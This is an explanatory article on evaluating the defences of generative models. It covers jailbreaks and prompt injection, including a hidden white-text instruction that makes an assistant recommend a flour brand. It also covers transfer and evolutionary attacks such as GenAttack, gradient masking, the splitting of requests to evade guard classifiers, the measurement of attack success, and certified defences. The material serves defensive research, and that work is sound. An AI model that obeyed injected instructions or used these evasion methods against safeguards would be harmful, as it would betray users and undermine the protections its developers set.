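# Testing the defences of generative AI with transfer and evolutionary black-box attacks

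## What is defended, and what an attacker without gradients can do

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new material, such as text, images or computer code, in response to an input, usually a written prompt. Chatbots and image generators run on such models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes generative AI from predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to its input. A program that labels a photograph "cat" is predictive. Researchers developed most methods for testing defences on predictive models, because they spent years attacking and defending image classifiers before chatbots became the main target.

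A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its crime novels and instructs it never to name the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks who the murderer is, but gives the name when the reader asks for a quiz on the last chapter with answers included.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which a third party hides instructions in material a model reads to turn the model against the user's intent. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page's owner has added a line, in white type on a white background, telling any AI reader to recommend one brand of flour, and the summary recommends it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other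 institutions, draws a similar distinction between jailbreaks, which mostly concern content that could harm the public, and injections, which target particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

### What the attacker can see

A neural network computes its output from the input and from a very large set of stored numbers, its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can also compute a gradient, which gives, for each part of the input, how much a small change there would move the output. That makes attacking an image classifier a matter of walking uphill. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the usual procedure as

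$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{normalize}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $L$ a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and $\alpha$ the size of a step. Proj pulls the image back whenever it strays too far from the original, so that a person would still see the same picture.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and weights, can observe the internal states and can compute any gradient. An attacker with black-box access and scores can only submit inputs and see the probability (or raw score) that the model gave to every possible label or next word-piece. An attacker with generation-only access sees only the finished text or final label. Scores matter because an attacker can use them to tell which failed attempt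 came closer to working, whereas bare outputs can look identical until the attack works. In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) call a black box with scores "light" and one without them "dark".

Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker plenty of computing power at every level. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and in their view a defence that is broken after a day on a rented cluster does not work.

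A transfer attack needs less access to the target than any of these. The attacker builds the attack on one model, the surrogate, and then uses it unchanged on another. This can work because inputs that fool one network often fool a similar one. In early versions, the attacker trained the surrogate on the target's answers, which took a great many queries. Someone who already has a suitable surrogate, such as a model with published weights, can prepare the attack offline and first contact the target with the finished version, so a developer who watches for repeated probing would see none.

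Transfer attacks are unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two image classifiers with the same architecture can differ considerably inside if their training started from different random values, and they say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defence that fails against a transfer attack therefore has a real problem, but withstanding one is a fairly easy test to pass.

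### Five ways to protect a model

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and broke all of them, fully or in large part. They sort these defences into four families. Restrictions on the surrounding system are a fifth family.

Defensive prompting adds protective text to what the model reads. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO uses an optimiser to find the wording of the protective prompt. These methods need few resources and no retraining. But the model receives both the protection and the attack as text, and nothing guarantees that the protection will prevail.

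Some developers defend a model by generating examples of attacks and training it to respond to them properly, hoping it will generalise to attacks it has not seen. Circuit Breakers does this mainly for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues see some reason to doubt that such training will generalise, based on experience with image classifiers. Training classifiers on a stored collection of attacks generalised badly. They became meaningfully robust only when the training process kept searching for new attacks, and then only against the type of attack it searched for.

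A guard classifier is a separate model, or a probe on the main model's internal states, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language classifiers that their makers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary product that serves the same purpose. A guard is easy to add because it doesn't change the main model. But its operator has to choose how strict to make it, and a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests, which makes the system less useful.

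Some defences rely on a secret to detect when outside text has taken control of a model. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text presumably contained instructions that it followed instead. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with the user's request swapped for a neutral summarising task. If the same action, such as sending an email, appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text and not from the user. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept a secret that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying. A fresh random key comes close to that standard, but a substitute task that is fixed and described in a public paper does not meet it.

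Limits built into the system's design restrict what can happen whatever the model outputs. A mail assistant might be able to draft messages but not send them, or a program might withdraw the model's tools once it has read a document from an untrusted source. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but an attacker who fools it can do less. Such limits also remove useful functions, and they do little against jailbreaks, where the harm usually lies in the text itself. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked is of this kind.

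### Gradient masking

A black-box test can find weaknesses that a white-box test misses. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a defence that stops every white-box attack would also stop every black-box attack. But a white-box test runs only particular attack programs, and a defence can disable those programs without making the model any harder to fool.

Tramèr and colleagues give a toy example in which an undefended classifier's final scores are rounded to extremely fine steps. The score is flat within each step, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The classifier's answers barely change, and the images that fooled it before still fool it. This is gradient masking, which in the terms of Carlini and colleagues means that the attack stops working but the set of successful inputs does not shrink. An attacker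 can still recover the slope by comparing the scores at two points a little way apart.

Gradient masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers bypassed six of those completely and the seventh in part. Some of the defences used operations with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that each gradient reflected only one random draw, or used such long chains of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large.

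One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the level of mercury in a thermometer. Its designers combined it with training on attacks and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under white-box attack, but 67% under their own transfer attack. A transfer attack should not be able to beat a white-box attack, which has more information about the model, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a symptom of masking. They repaired the white-box attack by replacing the encoding's step function with a smooth one when computing gradients. Accuracy then fell to 30%, lower than training on attacks achieves without the encoding.

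### GenAttack and the gradient-free check

If the gradients may be spoiled, an attacker can do without them. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, did so with an evolutionary attack, that is, a search that keeps a pool of candidate inputs, alters them, scores them and retains the best. GenAttack starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. It makes a small pool of copies, each with random noise inside a fixed limit, submits them, and computes for each copy $x$

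$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f(x)_c$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $c$, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. Fitness goes up as the wanted label gains on all the others together. The fittest copy passes unchanged into the next round. Offspring fill the other places: the program picks pairs of parents, favouring the fitter ones, takes each pixel from one parent or the other, adds a little new noise and trims the result back inside the limit. It stops when the classifier returns the wanted label or when the query budget, the number of times the attacker may call the target, runs out.

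This loop does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot disrupt it. It does use scores, which puts GenAttack at the middle level of access.

ZOO, the rival black-box method at the time, estimated gradients by changing pixel values slightly and measuring how the scores changed. A complete estimate for one full-sized photograph would take 536,406 queries for each step of the attack, so ZOO needed shortcuts to run at all. Alzantot and colleagues compared ZOO with GenAttack on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Against an undefended classifier, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 with a median of 11,081 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 18 with a median of about 2.6 million.

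Ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks carried over from other models, was the most effective protection against transfer attacks in a 2017 competition. GenAttack fooled a classifier trained this way on 95 of the same 100 photographs, using about twice as many queries. A defence can evidently do well against one kind of black-box attack and badly against another. Alzantot and colleagues also tested two defences with no usable gradient, again on ImageNet. When the defence was reduced colour depth, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of images and ZOO on 8%. When it was JPEG compression, GenAttack succeeded on 89% and ZOO on none.

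The JPEG figure should be discounted because the noise limit for GenAttack was three times as large there as in the other ImageNet tests. The 70% success rate on CIFAR-10 images, against a defence that deletes half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, should also be discounted. That defence makes the classifier's scores vary from one call to the next, so GenAttack had to query each candidate 32 times to average out the variation. The randomness greatly increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not stop it. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40% unless its operator retrained the classifier.

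Results like these made gradient-free attacks routine in evaluations. *REGroup* (2020), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, calls them standard practice for ruling out gradient masking. The AutoAttack test suite combines several gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free one named Square. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), accuracy under the whole suite was close to accuracy under a gradient-based attack alone, and the paper takes this as evidence that its defences do not mask gradients. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample showing that a defence can have none of the five symptoms usually checked for and still owe its apparent strength to masking. One of those symptoms is that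 black-box attacks beat white-box ones.

Against language models, gradient-free attacks are useful for more than checking the results of gradient-based ones. Text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the gradient is a poor guide even when no defence has distorted it. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

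### Adaptive attacks, and why the strongest one counts

The designers of those masked defences had mostly tested them, often thoroughly, with attacks that other people had developed against other defences. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to start after the defence is complete, know how it works, and be restricted only by the threat model, which is the defender's statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A fixed attack set, by contrast, is a list of known attacks replayed unchanged against each new defence. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests necessary but of very limited value.

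An evaluation described as adaptive can still overstate how well a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from major conferences and cut the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed, although nearly all came with an evaluation that their designers described as adaptive. One was a detector that added noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary picture. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It was detecting that standard attacks produce images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence or that lie unusually close to its decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered the image so that its scores moved towards those of a normal picture from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once they also accounted for the noise.

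Another of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately masked gradients by making the network's output jump in response to tiny changes in the input. Its designers claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for a plain version and 50.0% for a version trained on attacks. An attack that averaged the slope over many randomly perturbed copies of each image smoothed out the jumps and cut accuracy to 0% and 0.16%, respectively.

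No single technique worked on all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion now looks a little too strong, because Nasr and colleagues used general-purpose search and reinforcement learning for much of their work on language models. However, they still chose the attack to suit each defence, and they rate expert humans above automated attacks.

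When a defence is tested with several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input and only then averaging across inputs. Suppose three attacks are tried on ten inputs, and the first works on four, the second on three others and the third on none. The average success rate is 23% and the best single attack reaches 40%, but an attacker who has all three methods will use whichever works and so succeed on 70% of the inputs.

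The same reasoning explains why ordinary random testing is such weak evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may find it immediately. A defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack works, because a single working attack refutes the claim.

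A developer might argue that most real misuse is casual, so a defence that stops casual misuse is worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept this for guard classifiers, which they call useful but limited. Whether such a defence is enough depends on what the developer has claimed, since filtering out nuisance and keeping a determined person from dangerous material require different tests. Carlini and colleagues insist that attackers, too, keep to the defence's stated threat model. If the designers promised only to resist changes of a certain size, a larger change that succeeds may be worth publishing, but it does not count as a break.

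## How the success of an attack is judged

Most tests of a defence produce one percentage, the attack success rate, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, divide the number of successful jailbreaks by the number of inputs sent, which gives a rate per attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are usually calculated per task. A task is one thing the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing site, and it often counts as a success however many attempts it took.

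An attack's success rate per attempt can be far lower than its success rate per task. If a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten tasks, and exactly one attempt works on each, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per task.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt at a task has the same chance $p$ of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

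$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 1%, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding in one try, about 63% in 100 tries and over 99.9% in 800. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives almost no protection against someone who can make 800 of them, and a success rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

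Real attempts are not independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds on 43% of tasks after 100 attempts and 50% after 800, and further attempts add nothing. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the developer suspends after a few violations will do worse. If the operator has set the model to always pick its most likely next word, resending a prompt returns the same answer. Testers should therefore run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from a single-attempt rate.

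Counting the best of many attempts is a reasonable way to test whether a defence can be broken at all, but it is less suitable for estimating how often ordinary misuse succeeds. In their reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues took the best score from several tries in a session.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two well-known jailbreak papers use the label "Top-1" for different success rates. In one, it is the share of tasks on which at least one of about 50 attempts worked. In the other, it is the success rate of the single best prompt template across all tasks. The researchers chose that template using the same tasks on which they scored it, which tends to inflate the rate.

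### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing, which is like trying to show that a new drug is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. For two rates to be comparable, the tests behind them must use the same definition of a successful attack and the same mix of tasks, place the same limits on the attacker, and combine repeated attempts in the same way. The tests must also measure success accurately, which requires suitable prompts and a reliable judge.

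Their main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2, a Meta model with published weights. One attack, generation exploitation, left the harmful request unchanged and varied how randomly the model chose its words. The other, GCG, used gradients to construct a string to add to the request. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% and 31% and concluded that generation exploitation was more effective. But they drew 392 answers per request for generation exploitation and only one for GCG. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so the extra draws alone could explain the gap.

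Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-answer success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful answer on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. With 49 draws, a small chance is often enough to produce at least one harmful answer.

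A survey by Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per task. The best method succeeded on 88% of tasks against one version of Llama 2, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the survey's 160 requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and very random sampling, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, anyone proposing a new attack should first show that it works better than asking the same question 50 times.

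Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One in the "adult content" category asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten "political activities" requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. In certain categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without a jailbreak, which reflects the list of requests more than the models. Comparisons between categories are also unreliable, since one category may contain easier requests than another.

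Using the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer accidentally includes the test prompts in the training data for the next version of a model, the test no longer measures the same thing. A fair comparison can also require different procedures. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French.

### How reliable the judge is

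The cheapest way to judge whether an answer counts as a success is to have a program search it for certain words. Many researchers use a trained classifier, or give a language model the request and the answer and ask it whether the attack succeeded. Human raters are slower and more expensive.

To check an automated judge, researchers can ask people to label a sample of answers and see how often the two agree. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with people 90% of the time and never detects a success. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

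$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side returns each verdict. The judge that always answers "failed" gets a kappa of zero.

For success rates it is more useful to know two error figures separately. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

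$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, attackers beat each of two models exactly half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of answers from each. On the first model's answers, the judge catches 76% of successes (the true positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes (the false positive rate, or FPR), so the measured rate is 46%. On the second model's answers, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe, though only the judge's mistakes differ. A tester who knows both rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by TPR minus FPR, which gives 50% for both models.

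False positives matter most when a defence is strong. If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of nearly 6%. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a model never gave a harmful answer, a judge that wrongly counted 1% of its answers as harmful would still find at least one "success" in 392 answers on 98% of tasks, assuming its errors were independent.

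Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two automated judges often marked a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful. In the same work, the choice of judge changed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%. Another study they cite found that a word-matching judge scored one jailbreak at zero against every model, while a judge designed to detect made-up answers scored it as high as 43%. Developers who report success rates should therefore also report the judge's error rates for each model and each type of attack.

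### Attacks that exploit the scorer

An automated attack makes scoring errors worse because it searches for whatever earns a high score. If the scorer has a weakness, a long enough search will probably find it, and the attack can then score well without beating the defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection. An attack succeeded if it made the model produce a chosen phrase instead of its proper answer. The attacking program could write both the phrase and the text around it, and its score rose as the model became more likely to produce the phrase. The program soon began repeating one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. An undefended model would have repeated the string too, so the high scores gave no evidence about StruQ.

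One way to address this problem is to use one model to guide the search and another to give the final verdict, as Huang and colleagues did in their Llama 2 tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the measured success rate only modestly. That is weak reassurance, because Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so the two may well share the same blind spots.

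Nasr and colleagues checked by hand every attack scored as successful. They also recommend making the score match real success as closely as possible and reading what the attack produces. Their check removes false positives but doesn't recover successes that the scorer missed, so the resulting success rate may be slightly too low.

Prompt injection against an assistant with tools is often easier to score than a jailbreak. A jailbreak usually produces only text, so the judge has to decide whether that text is harmful. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran for human attackers, software checked what the assistant had done, such as whether it had followed the attacker's instruction.

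### What counts as a harmful answer

All these error rates assume a correct verdict to compare with, but people who run such tests are often unsure what it is. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Some interviewees described answers that began with a refusal but then supplied the forbidden material, and attacks that worked once but failed when repeated. Others found it hard to score an answer that went along with a dangerous request but contained invented or useless instructions. Two judges would get different success rates from the same answers if one counted any cooperation as a success and the other required the instructions to work.

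Differences in law and culture also make it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. Two practitioners could not say whether a model that supplied a pop singer's lyrics had broken copyright. Another had moved to a country with different drug laws and was unsure whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful. One practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. Anyone who reuses such a set without reviewing the labels adopts its makers' definition of harm.

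Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than automated judges, and eight reported using human evaluation or inspection. One interviewee had helped run a contest that produced more than two million chats, too many for people to read. Those who used language models as judges complained that the same prompt could receive different scores on different runs. One combined three automated judges, hoping that their errors would differ.

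Human raters did not solve the problem by themselves. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most practitioners in their study had no set criteria for choosing raters, and some relied on students or colleagues. For red-teaming specifically, none of the practitioners had worked with experts from outside computer science, although one said that only a professional could tell whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. A panel of computer science students may unanimously misjudge such an answer.

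The sample was small and mostly academic. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, all had a computer science background, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how common they are inside large AI companies.

### Whether an altered image still looks natural

A program can check whether an attack made an image classifier give the wrong label, but the attacker usually also wants people not to notice the change to the picture. Newer "unrestricted" attacks recolour or redraw parts of the image without the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so only people can confirm that the result looks natural.

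In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for testing whether people can tell altered images from real ones, and used it on six unrestricted attacks. They collected usable ratings from 346 people, with 50 to 74 assigned to each attack. Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones and rated them from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers screened participants for colour blindness, checked that they understood the task, and hid attention checks among the images.

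Fazlija and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings for real and altered images are close to each other, in this case within 0.2 points. An ordinary test looks for a difference between two groups and can miss a real one if there are too few raters, so finding no difference would not prove that the altered images looked real.

All six attacks failed to produce images that people rated as highly as real ones. The most convincing, AdvPP, had an average human rating of −0.52, against +0.59 for real images, but it fooled the classifier on only 8% of photographs. NCF, which recolours large areas, fooled it on 92% but had the worst human ratings, at −1.69 against +1.03 for real images. NCF would have been the best attack judged by the classifier's errors alone, and standard automated measures of image quality also ranked it first.

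The raters knew that some pictures were altered, so a casual viewer might notice less. The classifier was also specially trained to resist small changes, which may have pushed the attacks to make larger, more visible ones. Both factors could make the attacks look less natural than they would elsewhere, but the gaps are so large that claims of invisible changes still need a human check, including claims about altered pictures used against chatbots that can read images.

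Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate the images. It correctly recognised 96% of the real images and between 89% and 95% of the altered ones from four of the attacks. It recognised 61% of those from a fifth attack and only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found most convincing. A full set of GPT-4o ratings costs about $5, compared with about £215 for the human study. GPT-4o could therefore be a useful first filter for discarding obviously bad attacks, but it can't show that an attack is invisible.

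### Partial success

An attack can get past a defence and still produce a poor answer. For example, attackers often evade a guard classifier by breaking a request into pieces and telling the model to disguise its reply. The model then makes more mistakes because it has to reconstruct the question, solve it and encode the answer all at once.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, so that the answers could be checked objectively. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured against that baseline, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about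 half.

These two attacks would score the same if success meant only that the model answered. The difference could be important for dangerous instructions, since one wrong step may ruin a long procedure. But the loss of ability isn't reliable protection for a developer, because the two attacks reduced ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find others that reduce it less.

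Grading answers against those of an unguarded model captures partial success. A language model lists the points that a full answer to each dangerous question should contain, and several further language model calls check which points an answer covers. The answer counts as harmful if it covers at least half as many points as the unguarded model's answer. In the red-teaming contests for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of guard classifiers, an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it reached that level on more than five of eight questions.

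This is more informative than a yes or no, but it still depends on an automated judge and on the choice of the half-way mark as the threshold for success. An answer just below that mark counts as a failure even if it gives an attacker the one piece of information they lacked.

### The cost to ordinary users

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The rate is therefore only meaningful alongside measures of how well the defended system still does its ordinary work and how often it refuses harmless requests.

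Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections against guard classifiers looked like ordinary office instructions. A guard strict enough to block them would also block many genuine messages, and the guards they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

On a busy service, even a low refusal rate affects many requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, and a later one flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. The earlier version also increased computing costs by 23%, and they say that the refusals and added costs limited its practical use.

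The best way to compare two guards is to set them to the same false-refusal rate. Before comparing an older design with a newer one, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted both so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Otherwise the stricter guard might have scored better simply because it refused more.

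## Guarantees that hold against any attack within a stated limit

Tests can show that a defence fails, but they cannot rule out a successful attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within a stated limit defeats the defence. For example, the limit might be any 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) added to the end of a request. The proof covers every input within the limit, whether the attacker wrote it by hand, carried it over from another model or found it by evolutionary search.

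Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers. A typical one guarantees that the label will stay the same as long as the total change to the picture is below a set size. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that this kind of limit is a poor fit for jailbreaks. An attacker doesn't need to hide the changes, and may add a string longer than the request itself.

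### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed a defence called erase-and-check, with a certificate that covers attackers who add at most d tokens to a harmful request. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the tokens at the end. The defence deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to d, and a guard classifier checks the full prompt and each shortened version. If the classifier flags any of them, the defence blocks the prompt.

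The proof is short. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Once the defence has deleted as many tokens as $\alpha$ contains, the remaining text is exactly $P$. If the classifier flags $P$, the defence blocks the prompt, whatever $\alpha$ was. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{is-harmful}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \leq d$$

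where is-harmful is the classifier's own verdict, and each verdict counts as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe".

With d set to 20, the defence makes 21 checks, one on the full prompt and one after each deletion. These checks cover all of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere, because the defence has to try deleting every possible combination. For a 30-token prompt that may include up to three tokens added by the attacker, it checks the full prompt, 30 versions with one token missing, 435 with two missing and 4,060 with three missing, or 4,526 in total. For a 1,000-token prompt, the total would be about 167 million. Kumar and colleagues used very short prompts, with the harmless ones averaging about 14 tokens, but their faster classifier still took 28 seconds per prompt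 when allowing for six scattered tokens.

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the classifier recognises when nothing has been added to them. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the classifier, it recognised 92% of 520 such requests, so the certified detection rate is 92%. The proof does not cover the other 8%. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that they trained for the purpose, recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test set. That test was small enough that a classifier with a true miss rate of 2.5% could still have missed none, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples. For a different kind of harmful request, the certified rate would be the share of those requests that the classifier recognises.

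Even so, erase-and-check makes the classifier it relies on much more robust. A gradient-based attack on DistilBERT alone cut its detection rate from 100% to zero by adding only 12 tokens. Inside erase-and-check, the same classifier is certain to catch all 120 test requests if the attacker adds no more than d tokens.

A larger d doesn't lower the certified rate, but every extra check takes time and gives the classifier another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With d at 20 and tokens added only at the end, the Llama 2 version let through 97% of harmless prompts. When the attacker could insert a block anywhere, Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 2 only up to 12 tokens, because accuracy and speed were getting much worse. DistilBERT stayed above 98% up to 30 tokens, probably because its training included fragments of harmless prompts.

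A faster variant checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt. It caught over 90% of gradient-built attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. But it has no guarantee, because the sample may leave out the version with the attack text removed.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead makes N copies of the prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and sends them all to the model. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. The defence then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the majority.

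SmoothLLM works because a few typos usually ruin the strings that gradient-based attacks produce. GCG, the gradient-based attack from the Llama 2 comparison, succeeded on 98% of requests against an undefended model called Vicuna and on 51% against Llama 2. With more than six copies and random character swaps, SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1%.

If $\alpha$ now stands for the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the chance that the whole defence succeeds is

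$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, an $\alpha$ of 80% gives a success rate of 99.4%. But voting only helps if most copies defeat the attack, and an $\alpha$ of 40% gives a success rate of about 37%.

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working if and only if at least k of its characters change. They then count how many of the changed characters are likely to fall in the string. Their Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, of which nine on average fall in the string. An attack that fails after five changes will therefore nearly always fail, while one that can survive 11 will usually succeed.

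This guarantee is weaker than the one for erase-and-check, which covers everything an attacker can do within a limit on the input, such as 20 added tokens. This one assumes that the attack is k-unstable, and an attacker can try to avoid that property. An evolutionary search could test each candidate on several altered copies and keep the most robust, much as GenAttack averaged over repeated queries to defeat random pixel deletion. Robey and colleagues built an adaptive attack on a surrogate version of the defence and transferred it to the real one. It did no better than the ordinary attack, but a failed transfer is only modest evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks.

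Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption directly. They changed more and more characters in attack strings aimed at Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how often the attacks still worked. If the assumption held, success would drop to zero at some point. It declined gradually instead. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.165\, e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$$

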